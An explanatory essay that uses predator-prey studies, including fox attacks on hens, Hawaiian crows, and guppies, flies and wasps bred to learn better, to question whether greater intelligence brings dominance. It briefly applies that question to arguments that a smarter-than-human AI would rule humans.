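# Does greater intelligence bring dominance? The evidence from predators and prey

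## The claim that a smarter animal would take over

A common idea holds that the more intelligent side in a contest between predator and prey should end up in control. On this view, prey lose to predators because they are less intelligent. Two farm examples make the idea attractive. A fox can kill every chicken in a henhouse, even when there are dozens of them and together they outweigh it many times over. A grown cow weighs at least ten times as much as a wolf, so a herd could trample a pack. If the chickens or cattle were only a little smarter, it seems, they would notice their advantage, act together and get rid of the predator for good. People have applied the same reasoning to whole ecosystems, where the most capable animal should control the rest, and to artificial intelligence (AI), where a system more intelligent than humans should come to rule them.

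Hens appear to have killed a fox at least once. In March 2019 a fox entered a coop of 3,000 hens at an agricultural school in Brittany, and an automatic hatch closed behind it at sunset, according to Live Science's *Chickens Peck Intruder Fox to Death, Because They're Dinosaurs*. Students found the body in a corner the next day, with peck wounds to the neck. Nobody reported seeing the fight, and Simonet (2019), in *Predator becomes the prey*, called the hens only "the primary suspects". FarmingUK's *Up to 3,000 hens 'gang up' and kill fox* reported that local wildlife experts were surprised by the death and pointed out that the fox was young and inexperienced. When a fox had got into the henhouse more than a year earlier, the hens had fared badly. A change in the hens' intelligence is unlikely to explain the different outcome.

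The safety of a small flock usually depends on how well its owner has built the enclosure. In *Investigating the effects of red fox management on poultry beyond the controversy*, Pépin, Feuvrier and colleagues (2025) followed 231 henhouses in eastern France, nearly three quarters of which held fewer than ten birds. Predators took 1,105 birds in 3.8 years, and foxes or probable foxes accounted for about 48% of them. Where the researchers could work out how a fox had got in, 82% of cases were due to human negligence, a poor shelter or birds outside their pen. Of the ten henhouse features they scored, only protection along the top and the bottom of the fence made a measurable difference to fox attacks, at roughly 10% each.

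Cattle also complicate the claim, because a herd that stands its ground can already drive off wolves. In Western Landowners Alliance's *Herding to reduce depredation*, the rancher Hilary Anderson says that all her recent losses to wolves came in pastures where the cattle were scattered, and that she lost none of her herded heifers. This is one ranch's experience, without a controlled comparison, but the difference she describes comes from how people manage the animals and from habits the cattle can relearn. Mobbing an attacker does not require clever individuals either. The LessWrong post *Of Birds and Bees* asks why small birds do not swarm a larger attacker as bees do, although a single bird is much smarter than a single bee.

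### Four steps and four meanings

The claim that a little more intelligence would overturn a predator packs several claims into one:

1. A smarter animal has better tactics against its enemy.
2. Better tactics raise the animal's fitness.
3. Higher fitness spreads the trait through the species.
4. Once the trait is common, the species has power over its enemies.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. They also fail to distinguish four things that everyday speech groups together as "winning". *Intelligence* is the ability to learn, solve new problems and adjust behaviour to circumstances. *Fitness* is how many offspring an individual is expected to contribute to later generations. *Ecological success* is how abundant, widespread and persistent a species is. *Dominance* is the power of one species or agent to decide what happens to others, including whether they survive.

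Breeding fruit flies to learn better can make them less likely to survive. *When It Pays To Be Dumb* (Zimmer, 2004) describes an experiment in which researchers offered flies oranges and pineapples to lay their eggs on and dabbed one of the fruits with a foul-tasting chemical. Some flies learned to avoid that fruit even after the chemical was gone, and the researchers bred from those. They switched the bad fruit every generation so that the flies could not just evolve a dislike of pineapple. After a few dozen generations, these flies learned markedly better than ordinary ones. But when their larvae had to compete with ordinary larvae for yeast, fewer of them survived to adulthood. The experiment took place in a laboratory with limited food, and the better learners might have done better in a setting that rewarded learning more. Still, the result shows that step two needs its own evidence.

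An individual's fitness can also rise at the expense of its species. A male lion that takes over a pride often kills the cubs of the males he has driven out. The mothers then become fertile again sooner and bear his cubs. He leaves more descendants, but the lion population is smaller than it would have been.

The ʻalalā, or Hawaiian crow, is the clearest case of intelligence without ecological success. In *Discovery of species-wide tool use in the Hawaiian crow*, Rutz, Klump and colleagues (2016) gave 104 of the 109 birds then alive a log with food hidden in holes and crevices. Without any training, 78% of the birds, including 93% of the adults, picked up sticks and probed for the food. Many shortened a stick that was too long. Seven young birds that had never watched a skilled adult all tried to use tools, and most succeeded. Yet by then the species had been extinct in the wild for more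 than a decade, after losing habitat and catching introduced diseases.

Conservationists released 30 captive-reared Hawaiian crows into the forest on the island of Hawaiʻi between 2016 and 2020. The Hawaiian hawk learned to hunt them, about 25 died of various causes, and managers took the survivors they could catch back into captivity, according to the local news outlet Civil Beat (2026). The crows' skill with sticks did not give them dominance over the hawk, although captive-reared birds are a weak test of what a wild crow could do against one. Conservationists then moved the releases to Maui, where the hawk would not threaten the crows. All five crows released there in November 2024 were alive in October 2026, according to Maui Now's *ʻAlalā reach milestones on Maui* (2026). They still took food from automatic feeders and had not yet raised a chick.

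Chickens are enormously successful ecologically but not dominant. More than 26 billion are alive at any one time, a number few other vertebrates can match, and people decide when nearly all of them hatch and die.

### What natural selection rewards

Natural selection favours traits that help an individual pass on its genes, and the individual's rivals in this are mostly members of its own species. The third and fourth steps depend on the mistaken idea that a species evolves in order to beat its enemies.

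Suppose a fox kills ten hens a year from a flock of a hundred. One hen is more alert, so the fox is only half as likely to catch her as any other hen. Her yearly risk is about 5%, against 10% for the rest. She leaves more chicks, they inherit her alertness, and after enough generations every hen has it. If the fox is still hungry enough to catch ten a year, each hen's risk is back at 10%. Alertness spread because it gave some hens an advantage over others, yet the fox still catches as many hens as before. A real fox might find alert hens harder to catch and kill fewer, which would benefit the whole flock, but the trait would spread in either case.

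Selection can also limit intelligence. *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation*, a study of pigs and wild boar, states that a larger brain is adaptive only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, which include a constant need for energy and slower maturation. An animal that matures later has less time to breed. These drawbacks may explain why chickens have not become clever enough to defeat foxes.

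### Why farm animals are a poor test

For thousands of years, people have bred chickens and cattle partly to be easy to handle. Balcarcel and colleagues at the University of Zurich measured the skulls of 13 aurochs, the extinct wild ancestors of cattle, and of 317 domestic cattle from 71 breeds. Relative to body size, which they estimated from muzzle width, the cattle had brains 26% smaller on average, according to Phys.org's *More interaction with humans means smaller brains for cows* (2021). Dairy cows, which people handle every day, had the smallest brains. Fighting bulls, which breeders raise away from people and select for aggression, had brains nearly as large as aurochs did.

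Chickens also have smaller brains for their body size than their wild ancestor, the red junglefowl, though the cerebellum, a region that coordinates movement, takes up a larger share. In *Selection for Reduced Fear of Humans Changes Brain and Cerebellum Size*, Gjøen, Cunha and Jensen (2023) studied junglefowl bred for ten generations to be more or less afraid of humans, and found changes like those in domestic chickens. Breeding for tameness alone may therefore account for part of the difference. Captivity can shrink the brains of other animals too, but not always. *The endangered brain*, a review of captive animals' behaviour and cognition, notes exceptions such as the stripe-faced dunnart, a small marsupial whose brain stayed the same size over several captive generations.

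*Relative brain size*, or brain size compared with what is expected for an animal's body, is a common but imperfect measure of intelligence, and a smaller brain does not make a chicken stupid. Scientific American's *The Startling Intelligence of the Common Chicken* argues that people badly underrate the bird. Farm animals are also vulnerable to predators for reasons other than their brains. Many have never met a predator, and a fence can trap hens with a fox that gets in.

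It is therefore fairer to consider wild relatives, junglefowl instead of chickens and, because aurochs are extinct, bison instead of cattle. But being wild does not protect prey from predators. In 1962 foxes killed 825 adult black-headed gulls at a colony in Cumberland, 230 of them in a single night, according to a review of biologist Hans Kruuk's study *Predators and Anti-predator Behaviour of the Black-headed Gull*. Those gulls had not been bred to be less intelligent, could fly, and outnumbered the foxes.

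### A definition that settles the matter in advance

Some definitions of intelligence make the claim true automatically. If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in a wide range of situations, then whichever side wins has shown that it was the more intelligent. By this definition, the Brittany hens outsmarted their fox in 2019, and the earlier fox outsmarted the hens. The claim that the smarter side wins can then never be wrong, so it can't be used to predict who will win. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) argues against the definition on the grounds that it would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived, which is absurd.

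Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring intelligence separately, with a learning task or a puzzle, before looking at which animals ate which. Even then, a test can mislead if it rewards a single-minded search for food, which is risky where there are predators. Zimmer reports on small fish from streams in Panama, some living above waterfalls with few or no predators and others living below with several. In a laboratory maze, the fish from above found food twice as fast. The fish from below explored more of the passages, perhaps because a fish that attends only to food is soon eaten.

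### A sample of one

The best evidence that intelligence brings dominance is the human species. Humans resemble chimpanzees but are considerably smarter, and humans now decide whether chimpanzees have forests to live in. Writers on AI often argue by analogy that an AI smarter than humans would dominate them in the same way. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects that this is only one example. Chimpanzees are presumably smarter than the leopards, and in some places lions, that share their range, yet they do not dominate these cats, which sometimes kill them. The post's author knew of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls the rest, and suggested that humans differ from other animals in kind, and that animals with this difference beat those without it.

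The author called the post "underinformed musings" and invited corrections, so it is not reliable as a survey of animals, but its logic holds up without one. Humans differ from chimpanzees in general problem-solving, but also in language, weapons and the knowledge they inherit from earlier generations. A single comparison cannot show which of these differences made humans dominant. If power rises smoothly with intelligence, milder versions of human dominance should appear in other species throughout the animal kingdom. If power depends on crossing some threshold, other animals provide little evidence about what happens beyond it. The post leaves open whether a second threshold lies above humans.

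One of the replies to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* disputes the view of conflict behind the claim. In chess or Go, one player's gain is the other's loss, and the better thinker usually wins. Many contests in nature are closer to the *Hawk–Dove game*, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. Two animals want something worth V. A Hawk fights for it, while a Dove gives way to a Hawk and shares with another Dove. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining V or losing C through injury, so each gains (V − C)/2 on average. If C is greater than V, neither type takes over, and the population settles where a fraction V/C of the animals play Hawk, or one in five if V is 2 and C is 10.

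In a model of rivals competing for a resource, the more intelligent animal does not necessarily win. An animal that visibly cannot back down can beat a cleverer one that correctly works out that it would lose less by yielding. The model does not fit a fox hunting a hen, because a hen that yields dies. It fits better where prey can hurt the predator, as when a wolf meets cattle that refuse to run.

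Judging the claim for any particular pair of opponents takes a series of narrower questions:

- What does extra intelligence cost the animal that has it?
- How much does it improve the animal's chances against a predator?
- Would armour, speed, poison or more offspring do the same job for less?
- If the defence needs a group, does each member gain by joining in?
- How will the predator respond?
- Across many species, do the smarter ones control the others?
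- What did humans have that other clever animals lacked?
- How much can the human example support in an argument about AI?
- Which answers change when the more capable agent is an AI system?

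## Count what extra intelligence costs

A brain takes energy and time to build and further energy to run, and a hen that uses them on her brain cannot also use them on growth, eggs or another defence such as armour. People who imagine slightly smarter chickens usually overlook this trade-off. They assume the hen would lay as many eggs, mature as early and eat as much as before, but have better tactics against the fox. Greater intelligence spreads through a flock only if it gains a hen more surviving offspring than it loses her.

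### Why brain tissue is expensive

Nerve cells use energy for every electrical signal they send. Synapses, the junctions where one cell passes a signal to the next, use the largest part of that energy, according to *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates* (Heldstab, Isler and colleagues, 2022). An adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20–25% of its energy at rest. Leonard, Snodgrass and Robertson put the brain's share at 8–10% in other primates and 3–5% in other mammals.

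By those figures, a slightly larger brain needs little extra energy. If a mammal devotes 4% of its resting energy to its brain, a brain one tenth larger adds only about 0.4% to the total. Natural selection can act on differences that small, given enough generations. However, breeding experiments have found much larger drawbacks than we would expect from this calculation.

The brain also needs a constant supply of energy. Unlike a muscle, it can't rest when food is short, and even a brief interruption can damage it. A starving animal can burn its fat, but the fuel it makes from fat covers only 60–70% of the brain's needs. An animal therefore has to be able to feed its brain even in the worst weeks of the year. Heldstab and colleagues cite a comparison of 1,104 mammal species in which hibernators, which eat little or nothing for months, had smaller brains for their body size than relatives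 that don't hibernate. Thin air may have a similar effect. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* reports that two kinds of rodent have smaller brains at alpine elevations than lower down, where there is more oxygen.

### What animals give up for a larger brain

Humans appear to have large brains without using more energy overall. In *Brains and guts in human evolution*, the anthropologist Aiello compares a 65 kg man with an average mammal of the same weight. The man's brain is about a kilogram heavier and uses 14.6 watts instead of 3.0, yet his whole body uses no more energy at rest. To explain this, Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed in 1995 that a species can support a larger brain if another organ that uses a lot of energy becomes smaller (the *expensive-tissue hypothesis*).

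Few organs are candidates, because five organs use nearly 70% of the man's resting energy, according to Aiello's figures, though they make up just under 7% of his weight. Muscle is far heavier but uses little energy for its weight.

| Tissue | Mass (kg) | Share of body mass | Share of resting energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 1.3 | 2.0% | 16.1% |
| Liver | 1.4 | 2.2% | 18.9% |
| Gut | 1.1 | 1.7% | 14.8% |
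| Heart | 0.3 | 0.5% | 10.7% |
| Kidneys | 0.3 | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| Skeletal muscle | 27.0 | 41.5% | 14.9% |

Aiello and Wheeler then compared the man's organs with those of an average primate of his weight. His brain was 850 g heavier than expected, and his gut was 781 g lighter, about 60% of the expected weight. A kilogram of brain uses 11.2 watts and a kilogram of gut uses 12.2, so the extra brain tissue uses about 9.5 watts, which is about what the smaller gut saves. If the brain instead uses 20–25% of resting energy, the range given in more recent reviews, rather than Aiello's 16%, the smaller gut would offset roughly two thirds to four fifths of the extra brain tissue's energy use.

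The other organs could not shrink as much. The heart has to pump blood around the whole body, the kidneys have to produce concentrated urine, and the liver stores the glucose that the brain uses. To save the same energy on muscle, a man would have to replace 19 kg of it, or 70%, with tissue that used no energy.

A gut can shrink if the food is easy to digest. Digesting leaves takes a large gut with chambers for fermentation, while fruit, oily seeds and meat need a smaller one. Among 18 primate species, those with larger brains for their size tended to have smaller guts, with a correlation of −0.69. Aiello concludes that a rich diet made large brains possible, whatever made them useful. Cattle live on grass and ferment it in a very large stomach. If the hypothesis holds for them, they could not evolve much larger brains to deal with wolves unless they first found better food.

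Later comparisons of mammals did not find the trade-off between brain and gut. Ana Navarrete and colleagues at the University of Zurich examined 191 samples from 100 species and found that species with larger brains had less body fat, according to Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate*. *Big brains explained* (Potts, 2011) treats this as the typical trade-off in mammals and as evidence against the gut explanation. Fat and intelligence may be alternative ways to get through a lean season, since an animal can either live on its reserves or work out where to find different food. An animal that does both carries extra weight, which makes it slower and easier to catch, and its brain still uses a lot of energy. Humans are an exception, with large brains and plenty of fat.

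The gut trade-off does appear in some cold-blooded animals. Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*, found it among the cichlid fishes of Lake Tanganyika, and Heldstab and colleagues also list support from frogs and toads. Birds seem to save energy elsewhere. Species with heavier flight muscles tend to have smaller brains, and brains are smaller in species that migrate farther. Other animals support larger brains by taking in more energy. Across mammals, larger brains go with higher resting metabolic rates, and humans use up to 800 kilocalories a day more than other great apes. Humans may therefore have fuelled part of the brain with extra food, which weakens the puzzle that the expensive-tissue hypothesis was meant to solve.

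Hardly anyone has looked for the trade-off within humans. For *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling* (2024), Shirley Bezerra, Helle and colleagues scanned 70 young women of South Asian ancestry. They could not measure the gut, which moves too much during a scan, so they compared the brain with muscle and other organs, and separately with fat. Both estimates suggested a trade-off, but the margins of error were wide enough to include no trade-off or the opposite relationship.

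The comparisons between species all indicate that a larger brain takes resources from elsewhere in the body, but they differ on which part. Because species also differ in diet, climate and way of life, a correlation between brain size and gut size, or brain size and body fat, may have some third cause. Researchers can get around this problem by breeding animals for one trait and measuring what else changes.

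### Guppies bred for larger brains

Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues in Sweden did this with guppies, small freshwater fish, and published the first results in 2013. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* (Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues, 2015) describes the method. A researcher can weigh a guppy's brain only after killing the fish, so each pair first produced at least two clutches of young. The team then weighed the parents' brains and compared each one with the weight expected for a fish of that length. They bred the next large-brained generation from the offspring of the pairs with the largest relative brains, and the next small-brained generation from the offspring of the pairs with the smallest. They started with three populations of 75 pairs each, which gave them three large-brained and three small-brained lines, and they never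 mated full siblings.

After two generations, the large-brained lines had brains 9% larger than the small-brained lines, in bodies of the same size. Their guts were smaller, by 20% in males and 8% in females, and they had 19% fewer offspring in their first clutch. If that shortfall lasted through life, their young would need to be about 23% more likely to survive to breed for the large-brained fish to leave as many breeding offspring as the small-brained fish. The experiment compared lines selected for large and small brains and had no unselected lines, so the figures do not show how large-brained guppies compare with ordinary ones.

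To see whether the larger brains were useful, the team gave the fish a number test. They placed a card with two symbols at one side of a tank and a card with four at the other, and taught each fish one of the numbers by putting food only beside that card. Later they showed the cards without food and noted which way the fish swam first. Large-brained females did better than small-brained females, but brain size made no difference among males. National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal costs of big brains* suggests that the test may have suited females, which take more risks to find food and judge males partly by their black spots.

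In *Costs and benefits of evolving a larger brain*, Healy and Rowe (2013) doubted that the test showed better learning. They suggested that the small-brained fish might not have fed during training, and so had no chance to link the symbols with food. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied point by point in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. They said that the fish got no other food during the experiment and that all of them ate every day. This answers the point about feeding, although a fish could have eaten without ever inspecting the card on the side with no food.

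Healy and Rowe also asked whether large-brained fish might simply like the sight of four symbols. The team had tested untrained fish from the same lines and found no clear preference. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as theirs about 19% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the difference between the trained fish. An inborn preference is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the test doesn't rule out a weak preference.

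Another possibility was that large-brained fish were hungrier and so tried harder. In a separate test with 24 females, the team found no significant difference in how readily the fish ate. The 2015 follow-up, which measured the appetites of 120 adults, also found no significant difference, but its estimates were imprecise: large-brained females ate about 47 pellets at a feeding and small-brained females about 37, with a standard error of 7 on each figure. Healy and Rowe's last suggestion was that large-brained fish might rely more on sight and small-brained fish more on smell. The team answered that the brain regions that handle each sense should then have changed in relative size, and they had not. The team had also begun to test males in a maze with a better incentive, access to females at the end, and the large-brained males learned the route faster.

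Even if Healy and Rowe are right that nobody had yet demonstrated a benefit, the large-brained guppies still had smaller guts and fewer young. The 2015 follow-up found that large-brained females also grew more slowly during their first ten weeks, although fish that lived for two years ended up the same size. Smaller fish mature later and are more likely to die, so slow growth could matter a good deal in the wild. None of these tests included a predator, and a larger brain might help guppies enough against predators to make up for these disadvantages.

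Aiello welcomed the guppy results but told National Geographic that she was "a bit concerned with extending the conclusion beyond guppies", and wanted to see similar work on mammals such as mice. Goncerzewicz, Górkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities*, later studied mice from lines bred for high or low resting metabolism. In an automated cage, the high-metabolism mice learned faster which bottle held sugar water, and learned faster to avoid a bottle of bitter quinine. They had larger guts, livers, hearts and kidneys, but not larger brains, and the connections between their nerve cells strengthened more after stimulation. They showed no trade-off between brain and gut size, and met their energy needs by eating more. The study used only one high line and one low line, so the result needs repeating, but it suggests that an animal can become a better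 learner without a larger brain and still need more energy.

### Flies and wasps bred to learn faster

Selecting directly for learning avoids the question of what a larger brain is good for. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies that learned to avoid a foul-tasting fruit, and in 2003 they reported that the flies' larvae competed poorly for yeast.

Flies selected for better learning also lived 15% shorter lives on average than unselected flies, as Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found in *Learning ability and longevity*. They then tested the reverse, using flies selected in the laboratory for long life. When young, those flies learned almost 40% worse than flies from ordinary populations, though the gap closed with age. Because selection for either trait reduced the other, the link is unlikely to be an accident of breeding in one set of lines. How much the shorter lifespan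 would matter in the wild is less certain, since a predator may kill a fly before it grows old.

Burger and colleagues also argue that wild populations already have the genetic variation they would need to become better learners, because breeders can quickly improve learning in animals from fruit flies to rats. If better learning is useful, the most likely reason it hasn't spread in the wild is that it also harms survival or reproduction. The argument is only suggestive, because selection would also leave the variation unused if better learning brought wild flies too little benefit.

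A similar experiment with wasps found almost no drawbacks to better learning. *What are the costs of learning?* (Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues, 2019) tested *Nasonia vitripennis*, a tiny wasp that lays its eggs on fly pupae. Females fed on pupae for an hour on blue or yellow paper, and a day later were released in a maze with one colour at each end. Ten generations of selection raised the average score from 23 to 34, on a scale where 0 means no learning and 100 means that every wasp chose correctly. Four selected lines did not differ significantly from four control lines in lifespan, body fat, size, number of eggs or number of offspring, and earlier work on the same lines had found no difference in brain size. The selected wasps' memories started stronger and faded at the same rate as the controls' over five days, so they had not lost one kind of memory to gain another.

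The team did find one sign that better learning was a disadvantage. When they stopped selecting for it, the wasps' learning slowly declined. After 22 generations, these wasps still learned much better than the control lines, but not as well as lines the team had occasionally kept selecting. If better learning were a large disadvantage, it should have declined much faster.

The lifespan result is also weaker evidence than it sounds. At any given time, the selected wasps were about 22% more likely to die than the controls, but the margin of error ran from 12% less likely to 69% more likely. That range could include a loss as large as the one in flies. The harm to fly larvae appeared when they had to compete for limited food, whereas the wasps never had to compete or go hungry. They had regular honey and water in the lifespan test and fresh hosts in the fertility test. The experiment does rule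 out the idea that every gain in learning brings a large and obvious loss, and a modest improvement may do little harm to an animal with plenty to eat.

### Costs of learning and of growing up

The tests of larval competition, lifespan and egg production didn't require the insects to learn anything. Biologists call such a cost *constitutive* because an animal bears it whether or not it uses the ability. A hen with a larger brain, for example, needs energy to maintain it even on days when no fox comes.

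Learning adds an *induced* cost, which arises only when the animal forms, keeps or recalls a memory. Liefting and colleagues cite experiments in which fruit flies that formed long-term memories became less able to survive without food and water. A starving fly's brain shuts down this kind of memory. Animals may therefore be worst at learning when they are short of food, which can be when a new solution would help them most.

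Learning also has *ecological* costs, which come from what an animal does while it is still learning. It spends time exploring, makes mistakes that an animal with a good instinct would not make, and sometimes learns things that soon stop being true. A study cited by Liefting and colleagues found that among free-flying bumblebees, fast learners collected less food over their lifetimes than slow learners did. They think the real costs of fast learning in their wasps may also be ecological. Predators make the mistakes more dangerous. If a chick doesn't instinctively run from large moving shapes, it has to learn about foxes from experience, and the first encounter may kill it.

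Most of these demands come early in life. Young animals put even more of their energy into their brains than adults do, sometimes over half of everything they take in, and the brain does not work at full capacity until later. Heldstab and colleagues report that larger-brained mammals and birds spend longer in the womb or egg or dependent on their parents, grow more slowly, and breed later and less often. If brains keep getting larger, a species can reach what biologists call a *grey ceiling*, where it reproduces so slowly that it risks extinction. Help with feeding the young can raise the ceiling. Mammals whose fathers help reliably tend to have larger brains, apparently because the mother can count on the extra food. Chicks don't have such help. They peck up their own food from the first days, so they would have to find the energy for a larger brain themselves.

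Taking an extra year to mature can halve the number of breeding seasons a hen can expect. Suppose that half of all hens die each year, whatever their age, and that the survivors breed every year from the age of one. A newly hatched hen can then expect 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 breeding season. If she has a larger brain that takes an extra year to mature, she starts breeding at two, so she loses the first term of the sum and can expect only half a season.

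To make up for this, she has to live longer. If her chance of surviving each year is *s*, a hen that first breeds at two can expect *s*²/(1 − *s*) breeding seasons. That matches an ordinary hen's one season when *s* is about 0.62, so her intelligence has to cut her yearly risk of death from 50% to 38% before she gains anything. Suppose foxes account for 10 percentage points of the 50% risk, and cold, disease and hunger for the rest. A hen clever enough to escape every fox would have a 60% chance of surviving each year. She could expect 0.9 breeding seasons, and would still leave fewer chicks than an ordinary hen. These numbers are invented, and a full year is a long delay for a hen.

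## Measure what it gains against a predator

*Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues, 2015) tests whether larger brains protect guppies from predators. The researchers put large-brained and small-brained guppies in the same water as a fish that eats them and counted how many of each survived.

### Six streams with a predator in each

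The team divided a ring-shaped tank into six artificial streams. Each covered about three square metres and sloped from shallows half a centimetre deep to a pool 40 cm deep. Each stream received 800 adult guppies, with 200 large-brained and 200 small-brained fish of each sex. Coloured dots under the skin showed which line a fish came from. For the first six weeks there was no predator, and 99% of the fish survived.

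In week 7 the researchers added one pike cichlid to each stream. In the wild, pike cichlids prey on guppies by ambushing and chasing them. The guppies could retreat to the shallows, where the cichlid could not hunt. The researchers counted the survivors every week and stopped in week 20, when survival in the last of the four groups had fallen to about half.

| | Large-brained | Small-brained |
|---|---|---|
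| Females alive at week 20 | 50.2% | 43.6% |
| Males alive at week 20 | 38.3% | 40.0% |

Large-brained females were about 15% more likely to survive than small-brained females. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 1% of the time. The difference among males was small enough to be due to chance.

Better evasion is the most likely reason for the females' advantage, though the team did not systematically watch the cichlids hunt. Hunger is an unlikely cause of death, because the fish got almost as much food as they could eat. Old age is also unlikely, because the fish were less than a year old at the end and females from both lines had survived equally well before the cichlids arrived. The lines also did not differ in body size or swimming speed.

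Kotrschal and colleagues suggest that large-brained males did not benefit because their bright colours cancelled out whatever they gained from their brains. Large-brained males are more colourful than small-brained males, probably because some of the same genes affect both traits. Bright colours attract females but also make males easier for predators to see. In an experiment by the biologist John Endler, males became duller within two generations after he added a predatory fish to their ponds. Kotrschal's explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it by comparing bright and dull males with brains of the same size.

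### How the females may have stayed alive

Guppies often swim up to a predator and watch it, which biologists call *predator inspection*. The guppy can learn whether the predator is about to attack, and the predator sometimes gives up once it has been seen. But the guppies that inspect most readily tend to die first.

In *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies*, Van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues (2015) tested 336 fish from the same selected lines, alone, in pairs or in groups of four. They placed a fishing lure painted like a pike cichlid in the tank and filmed the guppies for 20 minutes. Large-brained females inspected the lure less often than small-brained females, and each inspection was shorter. They were just as active and reacted no differently to a blue coffee mug, so neither low activity nor a fear of new objects explains the result. Among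 males, brain size again made no difference.

Large-brained females may need less information to judge a threat, or take it in faster. If so, they could learn as much as other females while running less risk. Alternatively, they may have learned less, since inspection is one way a fish learns what a new predator looks like.

Their behaviour also depended more on group size. In pairs, large-brained females stayed much further from the lure than small-brained females did. In groups of four, they kept their distance only briefly, then came closer and began to use the lure as shelter. Van der Bijl and colleagues regard this flexibility as useful, because each fish in a larger group runs less risk. But the lure never attacked, and sheltering beside a real cichlid waiting in ambush could be fatal. The guppies had also never met a predator before, so the test doesn't show how they would behave after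 surviving an attack.

### A real advantage is not always a decisive one

In 13 weeks with a single cichlid, an average stream lost about 450 of its 800 guppies. About half of the large-brained females died, a lower share than among the small-brained females. Being slightly smarter helped the large-brained females survive, but it did not enable them to drive the cichlid out or stop it from hunting.

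The experiment also can't show that a stream containing only large-brained guppies would have lost fewer fish. Every stream held both kinds, so the cichlid could catch whichever was easier. With only large-brained guppies to hunt, it might have worked harder and eaten just as many, like the fox that still catches ten hens each year even though the whole flock has become more alert.

The advantage may even be too small for larger brains to spread. Large-brained guppies had 19% fewer young in their first clutch, so each surviving female produces about 0.81 times as many. Multiplying this by the survival ratio gives a rough balance:

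(50.2 ÷ 43.6) × 0.81 ≈ 1.15 × 0.81 ≈ 0.93

For every 100 young that small-brained females produce, an equal starting number of large-brained females would produce about 93. To produce as many, large-brained females would need a survival advantage of about 23%, which in these streams would mean a survival rate of nearly 54% instead of 50.2%.

The balance is close enough to 1, the break-even point, that small changes in the figures matter. In their paper on survival, Kotrschal and colleagues put the loss of offspring at about 15% instead of 19%, which raises the balance to 0.98. The survival advantage is also uncertain. Working backwards from the team's significance test gives a range of roughly 4% to 26%. Even if the 19% loss is exact, the balance could be anywhere from about 0.85, a clear loss, to 1.02, a slight gain.

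The calculation also treats 13 weeks as a lifetime. If the females' advantage continued for another 13 weeks, the survival ratio would rise to 1.15 × 1.15, or about 1.3, more than enough to break even. Females that live long enough to breed repeatedly might then gain more from a larger brain than the calculation suggests.

Other omissions make the benefit of a larger brain look greater than it is. Only adults faced the cichlids, although large-brained young grow more slowly and stay small for longer. The females in the streams were virgins, so nobody measured how well pregnant females escape. Females also pass their brain size on to their sons. A larger brain gave males no protection, though the brighter colours of large-brained males might win them more mates.

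A larger brain also seems to shorten a guppy's life when no predator is present. *Large brains, short life* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm, 2019) found that large-brained guppies of both sexes lived 22% shorter lives than small-brained ones in benign conditions. The shorter lifespan matters less where predators kill most fish before they grow old.

Several species hunt guppies in the wild, and a guppy is more exposed to them while it searches for food. A larger brain might shorten the search by helping the fish find food faster, or lengthen it because the brain needs more energy, so the overall effect on survival could go either way. This experiment, like the earlier tests, had no unselected guppies for comparison. Kotrschal and colleagues expect guppies with small brains and more young to succeed where predators are few and food is plentiful, and those with large brains and fewer young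 to succeed where predators are common and food is scarce or patchy.

### Do predators leave larger brains behind?

If that is right, guppies that survive a predator should have larger brains on average than guppies that never faced one. Vega-Trejo, Vila-Pouca and colleagues (2022), in *Predation impacts brain allometry in female guppies*, tested this with guppies that had not been bred for brain size. They ran the experiment three times with males and three times with females. Each time, they put 180 fish in a tank with a pike cichlid and waited until only about 15% were left, which took 3 to 7 weeks for males and 11 to 14 weeks for females. Another 32 fish lived in clear containers in the same tank, where they could see and smell the cichlid but it could not reach them. These fish served as the comparison because the mere presence of a predator can change how a fish's brain grows.

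The team predicted that survivors would have larger brains for their body size, but this was true only of the biggest females. Among small females, survivors had slightly smaller brains than the protected fish. Males showed no difference, and no brain region differed in either sex. Even the result for big females is uncertain, because the protected fish spent weeks in cramped containers, which may have affected their growth.

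Wild guppies fit the prediction better. For *Divergence in brain size and brain region volumes across wild guppy populations* (2022), Reyes, Bittar and colleagues caught 360 guppies at 18 sites in Colombia and gave each site a score from 0 to 5 for the number of major predators present. Guppies from riskier sites tended to have larger brains for their size. The score, which the team based on published records, its own observations and conversations with local people, was only a rough guide to danger. Brain size also differed between rivers, lakes and artificial ponds, so predators are only one possible cause.

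A difference between wild populations doesn't have to come from natural selection either. Vega-Trejo and colleagues cite an experiment in which male guppies that grew up with signs of a predator developed heavier brains than other males. They also describe results from other fish that contradict the prediction. Male killifish in Trinidad have smaller brains at sites with predators, and sticklebacks exposed to predators in an experiment had smaller brains too. One possible reason for the conflict is that predators thin out a population, which changes how much food each survivor gets and so how much energy it can spare for its brain.

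### The Predatory Intelligence Hypothesis

Most explanations of why some animals are more intelligent than others stress either the demands of social life or the difficulty of finding food in a changing environment. In *Predator-prey interactions as drivers of cognitive evolution*, Wooster, Whiting and colleagues add a third, the *Predatory Intelligence Hypothesis*. They propose that hunting and escaping are mentally demanding enough to drive the evolution of intelligence in both predators and prey. A prey animal should live longer if it is better at recognising a predator from a smell, a sound or a glimpse, remembering where it hunts, and deciding whether to run, hide or carry on feeding.

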